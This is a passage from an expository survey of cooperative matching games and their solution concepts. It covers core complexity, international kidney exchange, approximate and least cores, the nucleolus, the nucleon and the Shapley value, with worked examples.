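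| Matching | easy with at most two vertices each, coNP-complete with three | easy with at most two vertices each, coNP-complete with three |

The last two games are easy when there are few owners. This is usual in international kidney exchange, where only a handful of countries take part.

### The link with b-matching

The boundary between two and three vertices comes from a related family, b-matching games. In a b-matching, each vertex p can be in up to b(p) edges instead of one, but each edge can be used only once. A b-matching game has one player per vertex, such as a tennis club member who can enter several tournaments. Benedek and colleagues show how to translate b-matching games into partitioned matching games and back without changing the answers to questions about the core.

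The reduction from b-matching games to partitioned matching games uses a construction by Tutte. Each player i owns b(i) copies of their original vertex. Each edge ij becomes an edge between two new vertices, one adjacent to all copies of i and the other to all copies of j, and a new player owns both. Joining the copies of i directly to the copies of j would let the two players be matched more than once. If the original b-matching uses ij, the new vertices are matched to a copy of i and a copy of j; otherwise, they are matched to each other. Each edge in the b-matching therefore contributes two edges to the new matching, and every other edge contributes one. With unit weights, the size of a maximum matching is thus the number of edges in the original graph plus the size of a maximum b-matching. Giving each new player 1 and leaving the other players' shares unchanged turns a core allocation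 of the b-matching game into one of the partitioned matching game.

In the other direction, every vertex gets a limit of 2, and each owner gets a root vertex with an edge to each of the owner's vertices. Each root edge is worth 2v(N), which is enough that each vertex uses one of its two places for its root and has one left for an ordinary match. The two ends of a root edge share its value equally, and each owner's old share is divided equally among the owner's vertices. If a coalition includes a vertex without its root, that vertex has a place free for one more ordinary edge, but the edge earns at most v(N), which the vertex's own share already covers.

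If no limit exceeds 2, each connected piece of a b-matching is a path or a cycle, so only coalitions of these two shapes need to be checked for blocking. With a limit of 3, the pieces can branch, and the search becomes hard. The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a subgraph in which one vertex has two neighbours and every other vertex has three.

Every vertex of the graph becomes a player with limit 3, and a further player r with limit 1 can team up with any of them. Each vertex also gets twelve helpers. Each of three groups of eight helpers can earn 9, and every helper belongs to two of the groups, so the twelve must receive at least 27/2. In any core allocation, r receives nothing, and a vertex and its helpers receive exactly 15, which leaves at most 3/2 for the vertex. If the graph contains a subgraph of the required kind with m vertices, adding an edge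 from r to the vertex with two neighbours lets r and the subgraph's players all team up to their limits. Together they earn (3m + 1)/2 but receive at most 3m/2, so the core is empty. If no such subgraph exists, giving r nothing and everyone else half their limit is a core allocation.

The core of a b-matching game on a bipartite graph is never empty, but checking whether an allocation is in the core is still coNP-complete when each vertex can have up to 3 matching edges.

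### Kidney exchange with credits

A core allocation may give a country 5.5 transplants, but countries cannot settle the half transplant with money. Benedek and colleagues build on a credit system that Klimentova and co-authors introduced. In each round, the programme uses a rule such as the Shapley value to calculate a fair share for each country. The country's target is this share plus its credits from earlier rounds. Among the largest matchings, the programme chooses one that comes as close as possible to the targets. It carries the differences over as new credits. If two countries have targets of 5.5 and 4.5 but receive 6 and 4 transplants, they start the next round with credits of −0.5 and 0.5.

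"As close as possible" means minimizing the largest deviation from any country's target, then the second largest, and so on. When all swaps count equally, a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a matching. Its main step tests whether some largest matching gives each country p between a and b transplants, where the bounds may differ between countries. The test adds dummy vertices to the graph. If p has m pairs, m − b of the dummies can match only with p's pairs, so at least m − b of p's patients go without a kidney. Another b − a dummies can match either with p's pairs or with other dummies of this second kind, so the number of transplants can vary between a and b. A matching within all the bounds then corresponds to a perfect matching of the enlarged graph, with one extra vertex added if needed to make the total number even.

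The problem becomes NP-hard when swaps have different weights, even if there are only two countries, or many countries but only two different weights. Weights can differ in practice because a treatment called desensitization lets patients accept an otherwise unsuitable kidney with almost the same chance of success. Swaps that need the treatment have a weight slightly below 1.

Benedek and colleagues summarize simulations in which all swaps counted equally. One set compared four rules for setting the fair shares: the Shapley value, the nucleolus (a rule based on the least satisfied coalitions) and two rules that are easier to compute, the benefit value and the contribution value. Almost all the proposed shares and actual outcomes were core allocations, and the Shapley value gave the best results. Two earlier studies, which allowed three-way exchanges but could handle far fewer countries, also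 favoured the Shapley value.

When exchange cycles can have any length, the core of the partitioned game is never empty, and an allocation in it can be found quickly. Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2025), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, credit this result to Benedek and co-authors, who also proved that checking whether a given allocation is in the core remains coNP-complete.

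### Kidney exchange without transferable payoff

Csáji and colleagues argue that dropping transferable payoff is more natural. In their model, a country's payoff is the number of its own patients who receive a kidney, and an outcome is a matching instead of a division of the total. Suppose one country has pairs 1 and 2, another has pair 3, and pair 2 can swap with either of the others. The two possible swaps each treat two patients. The first country prefers the swap between its own pairs because it treats both its patients, and it can arrange this swap without the other country.

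The core has two versions in this game. A matching is in the weak core if no coalition of countries can rearrange its own swaps so that every member treats more patients. It is in the strong core if no coalition can do so with at least one member better off and none worse off. Suppose three countries have one pair each and any two can swap, as in the tennis club's triangle. Any single swap is then in the weak core, because the country left out cannot pay a partner that already has a kidney to switch. The strong core is empty, since a partner would lose nothing by switching.

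- If each player owns two vertices, the weak core is never empty, and a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether the strong core is empty. Finding a cheapest matching is easy in the strong core but NP-hard in the weak core.
- If players can own three vertices, it is coNP-complete to check whether a matching is in either core, and NP-hard to decide whether the strong core is empty.
- If the number of players is fixed, all these problems take polynomial time, however many vertices each player owns.

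Collette proved that the weak core is never empty with two players, but it can be empty with three players who own seven vertices each. An empty weak core may be rare in practice. Csáji and colleagues report that Collette generated realistic kidney exchange pools with a standard simulator and always found a matching in the weak core.

Stability also does not require giving up any transplants in this model. For any matching, some largest matching includes all the same patients. If the original matching is in the core, so is this largest one, because no country is worse off and no coalition has a new reason to leave.

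These results assume that each country's pool is given, but a participant can also hide pairs. Csáji and colleagues note that American hospitals often keep easy-to-match pairs for themselves, and that many international programmes in Europe receive only pairs that the national programmes could not match. Ashlagi and Roth proved that if a mechanism never makes it worthwhile to hide pairs and never leaves a participant worse off than it would be alone, it cannot guarantee more than half of the largest possible number of transplants.

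## Empty cores and the choice of a single allocation

The members of the tennis club have to divide their winnings of 1, even though every division gives some pair a reason to leave. The matching game on the path a–b–c–d has the opposite problem, because its core is a triangle of allocations and the players can receive only one.

### Approximate cores

If each club member gets 1/3, every pair receives 2/3 of what it could earn. An allocation of a value game is in the α-approximate core if every coalition S receives at least α · v(S). Vazirani also lets the payments add up to less than v(N). In a cost game, Lu and colleagues require each coalition's charge x(S) to be at most its own cost c(S), but the total charge x(N) only has to be at least α · c(N). Someone outside the game has to pay any shortfall.

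For packing games, the largest possible α is the true optimum divided by the optimum p of the linear relaxation, and for covering games it is the inverse of that ratio. The proof uses the same dual programs as the integrality theorem.

- In a packing game, an optimal dual solution pays every coalition at least its value, but its total is p. Multiplying all payments by v(N)/p makes them affordable, so this factor is possible. Conversely, if x is in the α-approximate core, then x/α satisfies every core inequality and must total at least p. Since x totals at most v(N), α is at most v(N)/p.
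- In a covering game, p is the most that the players can pay in total without giving some coalition a reason to leave, so the best factor is p/c(N).

On the triangle, both relaxations have value 3/2, and the factor is 2/3 for matching and 3/4 for vertex cover. In the vertex cover game, the three edges each pay 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 of the total cost of 2 has to come from outside.

On a complete graph with n vertices, the relaxations of maximum matching and minimum vertex cover both have value n/2. A largest matching leaves out at most one player, but a vertex cover needs n − 1 vertices.

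| Vertices | Best factor, matching | Best factor, vertex cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 5/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 101 | 100/101 | 101/200 |

The vertex cover factor n/(2n − 2) approaches 1/2 as n grows, and no graph has a factor below 1/2. In an optimal fractional cover, whose values total p, every edge has an end with a value of at least 1/2. The vertices with such values form a cover, and there are at most 2p of them, so the cost is at most 2p. The players can find in polynomial time charges that total p, so they can raise at least half of the cost even when nobody can compute it.

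In colouring games, the share of the cost that the players can pay may be arbitrarily small. Let each player represent a choice of k items out of 3k, and let two players conflict when their choices have no item in common. All players who chose a given item can share a colour. Giving each of these 3k groups weight 1/k covers every player exactly once, so the relaxation has value at most 3. Lovász proved in 1978 that this graph needs k + 2 colours, so the players can pay at most 3/(k + 2) of the cost.

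### Guarantees for matching and edge cover

For matching games, Vazirani proves that a factor of 2/3 is always possible, whatever the teams earn.

1. Find an optimal fractional matching in which the edges with value 1/2 form separate odd rings and all other edges have value 0 or 1. Find optimal dual payments as well.
2. In each ring of 2k + 1 players, multiply the payments by 2k/(2k + 1). Leave everyone else's payment unchanged.

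No multiplier is below 2/3, so every pair receives at least 2/3 of what it could earn. The players also earn enough to cover the payments. The dual solution pays neighbours in a ring exactly what they earn together, so a matching that leaves out only one ring player earns the ring's total payment minus that player's share. Averaged over all 2k + 1 choices of the player left out, the matching's earnings are 2k/(2k + 1) of the total, and the best choice earns at least the average.

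The triangle shows that no larger factor works for every matching game, but some games allow a larger factor than this method guarantees. Suppose two new players join the tennis club, and they can earn 1 with each other but nothing with anyone else. The club now earns 2 and the relaxation has value 5/2, so a factor of 4/5 is possible if everyone gets 2/5. Vazirani's method instead gives the original three members 1/3 each and lets the new pair keep its 1. The higher factor requires moving 1/5 from the new pair to the original members, although the pair gains nothing from playing with them.

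For edge cover games, Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee of 3/4, which improves to ℓ/(ℓ + 1) if the graph has no triangles and its shortest odd cycle has length ℓ. They also state that no larger factor works for all edge costs on the same graph. This is true of a single odd cycle but not of every graph. Suppose that each vertex of a triangle has one additional neighbour, which has no other edges. Every edge cover must include the three edges to these neighbours, and those edges already cover every vertex. The relaxation has the same solution, so the core is nonempty for all edge costs.

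### The least core

Instead of a common fraction, one can allow every coalition the same absolute shortfall. The excess of a coalition is x(S) − v(S), the amount by which its payment exceeds what it could earn. The least core consists of the allocations that make the smallest excess as large as possible:

maximize ε

subject to x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) + ε for every nonempty coalition S other than N.

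If the core is empty, the best ε is negative, and a leaving fee of −ε is the smallest that would keep the grand coalition together. In the tennis club, this fee is 1/3.

*Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth, 2018) gives a larger example, in which five players form a ring. Player 1 can earn 2 with either neighbour, player 2 or player 5, and each of the other three neighbouring pairs can earn 1. The best matching is worth 3, but taking half of every edge gives 7/2, so the core is empty.

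The five coalitions of four players determine the least core. The one without player 1 can earn 2 and the others can earn 3 each, for a total of 14. Each player belongs to four of these coalitions, so the amounts the coalitions receive add up to 4 · 3 = 12. Their excesses therefore add up to 12 − 14 = −2, and the smallest is at most −2/5. It can equal −2/5 only if all five do, which gives player 1 a share of 7/5 and the others 2/5 each. No other coalition falls further short, so this is the only allocation in the least core.

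### The nucleolus

The least core often contains many allocations because it maximizes only the smallest excess, that of the worst-off coalitions. Schmeidler's nucleolus, introduced in 1969, maximizes the smallest excess, then the second smallest, and so on through the whole list, among the allocations that give each player at least what they could earn alone. This procedure selects exactly one allocation, which is in the core whenever the core is nonempty.

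Maschler, Peleg and Shapley compute it by a sequence of linear programs. On the path a–b–c–d, the matching game needs two.

1. The first program is the one for the least core. The pairs {a,b} and {c,d} can earn 1 each and together receive the full 2, so their excesses add up to 0 and ε cannot be positive. Every core allocation attains ε = 0. The solutions are therefore the core, (s, 1 − s, 1 − t, t) with s and t at least 0 and s + t at most 1.
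2. The excesses of {a,b} and {c,d} are 0 throughout the core, so the second program ignores these coalitions and maximizes the smallest excess among the others. That excess is always s (for a alone), t (for d alone) or 1 − s − t (for b and c). These three numbers add up to 1, so the best possible minimum is 1/3, at s = t = 1/3.

The nucleolus is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

These shares also have a bargaining interpretation. Player b could leave a, offer c the 2/3 that c already gets, and keep 1/3, while a has no alternative. If b first takes this 1/3 from the pair's earnings and the two split the remaining 2/3 equally, a gets 1/3 and b gets 2/3. Könemann and colleagues trace this bargaining model to Cook and Yamagishi and report that it agrees with laboratory experiments. In a matching game with a nonempty core, the nucleolus always divides each pair's earnings in this way.

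### Computing the nucleolus

For n players, the sequence has at most n programs, but each can have a constraint for almost every coalition. In a matching game, the first program is manageable. To find the coalition with the smallest excess, one subtracts the shares of each edge's two ends from its earnings and then finds a maximum-weight matching. Later programs are harder because the search must exclude coalitions whose payments are already fixed, and a matching algorithm may keep returning them.

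If the core of a matching game is nonempty, constraints for edges and single players are enough to determine the nucleolus. For weighted matching games with an empty core, the complexity of computing the nucleolus was an open question from 1998, and Deng and Fang conjectured in 2008 that the problem is NP-hard. Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth proved that it can be solved in polynomial time.

1. They look for the matchings whose players have the smallest excess under every least core allocation, and call them universal.
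2. These matchings reveal separate groups, each with an odd number of players. Whichever single player one picks from each group, some universal matching includes exactly the other group members.
3. The players in a universal matching receive the same total in every least core allocation. Comparing two universal matchings that differ only in which member of a group they leave out shows that all members' shares must change by the same amount from one least core allocation to another.
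4. Because of this symmetry, a short list of constraints on edges and single players can replace the constraints on coalitions in every program.

The ring of five is a single group, so all five shares would have to change by the same amount. Their total is fixed, so none of them can change. The least core is therefore a single point, which matches the direct calculation.

In b-matching games, players can have several partners at once. *On the Complexity of Nucleolus Computation for Bipartite b-Matching Games* (Könemann, Toth and Zhou, 2021) proves that when players can have up to three partners, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given allocation is the nucleolus, even if the graph is bipartite, every pair earns 1 and nobody has more than seven possible partners.

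Their proof adds five helper players for each vertex of a bipartite graph. Each resulting set of six forms two groups of three, with every player joined to all three players in the other group. If every player has a limit of 3, each set of six can earn 9 alone, and the proposed allocation pays everyone 3/2. Suppose the original graph has a subgraph in which two vertices have two neighbours and all others have three. If this subgraph has m vertices, it has 3m/2 − 1 edges, so its players have an excess of only 1. Without such a subgraph, every coalition has an excess of at least 3/2, except unions of complete sets of six, which have an excess of 0. The allocation is the nucleolus exactly when no such subgraph exists, and finding one is NP-hard.

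The case where players have a limit of 2 is still partly open. The same paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for bipartite graphs in which only a fixed number of players on one side have a limit of 2, and for games in which every player has a limit of 2 and the same pair may team up twice.

Könemann and Toth compute the nucleolus of b-matching games in polynomial time on graphs of bounded treewidth, whatever the limits. In each round they record one coalition whose payment has become fixed and exclude every coalition that is a linear combination of the recorded ones. Finding the smallest excess among the remaining coalitions can be NP-hard even when finding it among all coalitions is easy. They therefore replace the exclusion rule with conditions on remainders modulo small primes, which a dynamic program can track as it works through the graph piece by piece. Their method works for any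 game in which such a program can find the coalition with the smallest excess.

Computing the nucleolus is NP-hard for flow games and spanning tree games, even though their coalition values are quick to compute and their cores are never empty.

### Objections to the algorithms

In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, Meinhardt (2026) rejects a 2025 algorithm by Maggiorano and co-authors for convex games, in which a player's contribution never falls as the coalition they join grows. The algorithm breaks a game into reduced games on smaller groups, where a coalition may also use outsiders if it pays them their shares. The nucleolus of the full game, restricted to a group, is the nucleolus of that group's reduced game. Meinhardt objects that the core and other solutions also have this property, so the property cannot single out the nucleolus.

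That alone does not show that the algorithm is wrong. A reduced game has only one nucleolus, so an algorithm that constructs the right reduced game in advance and then finds its nucleolus gets the right shares. The objection holds only if constructing the reduced game requires shares the algorithm does not yet know. In any case, the objection hardly concerns matching games, because a matching game in which all teams earn 1 is convex only when nobody has two possible partners.

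Meinhardt also objects that rounding errors can make the ellipsoid method fail, which limits its practical value. This applies to running Könemann and colleagues' algorithm with rounded numbers, since they say it "relies heavily on the ellipsoid method". It doesn't affect the proof that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, which assumes exact arithmetic with fractions. Once the universal matchings are known, the remaining programs are also small enough to solve with any linear programming method.

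The ellipsoid method is unnecessary for some matching games. In *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games*, Aziz and Csáji (2026) cite two combinatorial algorithms that take about n⁴ steps, one for games with a nonempty core and one for games in which all teams earn the same. They list a combinatorial algorithm for weighted games with an empty core as an open question.

Meinhardt's alternative computes a point of the prekernel, the set of allocations at which any two players have equally strong claims against each other. It takes about n³ steps if the prekernel is a single point and the strongest claims are quick to find. In spanning tree games, finding the coalition with the strongest complaint is hard, so the method does not avoid the hardness result.

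### The nucleon

A coalition that receives 90 but could earn 100 falls short by more than one that receives 1/2 but could earn 1, but the second loses a much larger fraction of what it could earn. The nucleon, which Faigle and co-authors introduced in 1998, compares the ratios x(S)/v(S) instead of the differences. It makes the smallest ratio as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Like the nucleolus, it lies in the core when the core is nonempty, but unlike the nucleolus, it can contain several allocations. If two players can earn 1 together and 0 alone, every split belongs to the nucleon, because a player who earns 0 alone has no ratio to compare.

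When the core is empty, the first step gives the best factor for the approximate core. In the ring of five, this factor is 3 divided by 7/2, or 6/7. The relaxation's only optimal dual solution assigns 3/2 to player 1 and 1/2 to each of the others, so the nucleon gives 9/7 to player 1 and 3/7 to each of the others.

In the tennis club with the additional pair, the nucleon gives everyone 2/5. The nucleolus gives the original members 1/3 each and the new players 1/2 each, so the pair keeps all it earns. Because the nucleon compares ratios, it can move money between groups that have no dealings with each other.

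Aziz and Csáji use this transfer to prove hardness. They take a game in which it is hard to decide whether the core is empty, and add a separate pair who can earn 1. In the nucleon, the pair receives exactly 1 if the original core is nonempty and less than 1 if it is empty, so an algorithm for the nucleon could be used to decide whether the core is empty. Finding a nucleon allocation is therefore NP-hard for b-matching games with limits of up to three, and for partitioned matching games in which an owner can have up to three vertices. The cases with a maximum of two are open.

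The result for partitioned games matters for kidney exchange only if many countries take part, because with few countries one can list every coalition and solve the linear programs directly.

A polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary matching games has existed since 1998. Aziz and Csáji replace its linear programs with shortest paths and minimum-cost flows. This works because the only constraints at each stage are the fixed total and the lower and upper limits on the shares of pairs and single players.

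### Matroid and transversal games

*Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a game whose players are the elements of a matroid. A coalition earns the maximum number of disjoint bases it contains, where a base is an independent set not contained in a larger one. If the matroid comes from a connected graph, the players are edges and the bases are spanning trees. On a triangle, any two edges form a spanning tree and earn 1. All three edges also earn only 1, because no two spanning trees of a triangle are disjoint, so this is the same game as in the tennis club example.

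Suppose that towns u and v have two parallel roads between them, and that town w has one road to each. The grand coalition earns 2, because its roads form two disjoint spanning trees, each with one parallel road and one of w's roads. One of w's roads can replace a parallel road in a tree, because w's two roads also link all three towns. A parallel road cannot always replace one of w's roads, because the two parallel roads don't reach w. In every core allocation, the parallel roads get p each and w's roads get 1 − p each, with p between 0 and 1/2. Among the excesses that vary with p, the smallest is either p, for a parallel road alone, or 1 − 2p, for w's two roads together. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the nucleolus pays 1/3 to each parallel road and 2/3 to each of w's roads.

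The algorithm generalizes this example. It takes a largest packing and records which elements can replace which others. Elements that can replace one another, directly or through a chain of exchanges, form a block and get equal shares in the core. One-way replacements order the blocks, and each block's position determines its share in the nucleolus. If the core is empty, the algorithm uses a fractional packing instead, so it can compute the nucleolus in polynomial time in every case.

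Liu and colleagues use a similar partition for matroid covering games, which include the arboricity game. It also gives the nucleolus in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty. In the arboricity game on a triangle, covering the edges takes two cycle-free sets, and the nucleolus assigns 2/3 to each edge.

*S–T* transversal games need two such orders, one for each class of vertices, and each edge receives the sum of two prices. *The Core and the Nucleolus of $S$-$T$ Transversal Games* gives a combinatorial algorithm for the nucleolus, but only for games with a nonempty core. In the earlier example on the path a–b–c–d, where a coalition earns 1 if it contains both ab and cd, the nucleolus gives those two edges 1/2 each and bc nothing.

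When the core is empty in these three families, some allocation still comes close to satisfying its conditions. The true optimum is the optimum of the relaxation, rounded down for packing games and up for covering games. If the grand coalition in a packing game earns k, with k at least 1, the relaxation's value is below k + 1, so the best factor is above k/(k + 1). If the grand coalition in a covering game costs k, the relaxation's value is above k − 1, so the best factor is above (k − 1)/k.

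### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does not compare coalitions' complaints but averages each player's contributions over all arrival orders. For n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The fraction is the probability that the members of S are exactly the players who arrive before i. No other rule has all four of these properties: it distributes exactly v(N), treats interchangeable players equally, pays nothing to players who never contribute, and gives the sum of two games the sum of their allocations.

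When the players on the path a–b–c–d arrive in random order, each is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last. The first player adds nothing, and the last always raises the value from 1 to 2.

- Player a contributes 1 to {b} but nothing to {c} or {d}. Among pairs, a contributes only to {b,d}, since {b,c} and {c,d} still have only one team after a joins. The share is 1/4 · (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) = 5/12.
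- Player b contributes to {a} and {c}, and to {a,c} and {a,d}. The share is 1/4 · (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 7/12.

By symmetry, the Shapley value on the path a–b–c–d is (5/12, 7/12, 7/12, 5/12). It is in the core, because a and b together receive exactly 1, as do c and d, while b and c receive 7/6. If d is removed, the Shapley value becomes (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which is outside the core because a and b together get 5/6 although they can earn 1. The only core allocation on this shorter path gives everything to b. Benedek and colleagues point out that the Shapley value of a matching game can lie outside a nonempty core.

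The Shapley value has a simple formula in induced subgraph games but not in matching games. In *Shapley Meets Shapley*, Aziz and de Keijzer (2013) proved that computing it for matching games is #P-complete even if every team earns 1. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In such a game, a player's share is the fraction of arrival orders in which they enlarge the matching, so computing the share means counting those orders. The hardness proof starts from the problem of counting the vertex sets of a given size that have a perfect matching. For spanning tree games, Kazutoshi Ando proved in 2012 that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard even if every link costs 0 or 1.

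A good approximation is much easier to compute. Aziz and de Keijzer give a randomized algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error. Averaging a player's contributions over random arrival orders works because each player's share is at least 1/(n(n − 1)) of the most they can ever contribute. They contribute that maximum whenever their most valuable partner arrives first and they arrive second, which happens in one of every n(n − 1) orders.

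Exact computation is feasible on some graphs:

- On a path, it takes about n⁴ steps. One counts the coalitions in which the player extends a segment with an odd number of players, or joins two segments that do not both have an even number.
- On a ring in which every team earns 1, all players get the same share by symmetry.
- If the players fall into a fixed number of groups whose members are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many players from each group have arrived. This also works for spanning tree games.
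- On graphs of bounded treewidth, Greco and co-authors found a polynomial-time algorithm for matching games in 2017. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (2022) points out that the degree of the polynomial may grow with the treewidth.

### Comparing the rules

The three rules give different answers on the ring of five. The last two columns show the largest amount by which any coalition receives less than it could earn, and the smallest fraction of what it could earn that any coalition receives.

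| Rule | Player 1 | Players 2 and 5, each | Players 3 and 4, each | Largest shortfall | Smallest fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Nucleon | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Shapley value | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 80% |

The nucleolus has the smallest possible shortfall and the nucleon has the largest possible fraction, but the Shapley value has neither. It rewards players 2 and 5 for being possible partners of player 1, even though the other four players can still earn the full 3 if either one is left out.

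| Rule | In the core if the core is nonempty | Weighted matching games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | yes | polynomial | contains the nucleolus, but leaves a choice |
| Nucleolus | yes | polynomial | NP-hard for b-matching with limit 3, flow and spanning tree games |
| Nucleon | yes | polynomial, without linear programming | NP-hard for b-matching with limits up to 3 |
| Shapley value | not always | #P-hard exactly, easy to approximate | #P-hard for spanning tree games |

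For matching games, the rules that protect coalitions are also easier to compute exactly. An approximate Shapley value may be accurate enough for dividing money, but we cannot use it to check whether a coalition owed exactly its earnings receives them.

Under each of these rules, a player's share can fall when a new player joins. When d joins the path a–b–c as a neighbor of c, the share of b falls from 2/3 to 7/12 under the Shapley value and from 1 to 2/3 under the nucleolus, because c now has another possible partner. No rule that always selects core allocations can prevent such losses on every part of the path a–b–c–d, because this path has no population monotonic scheme.
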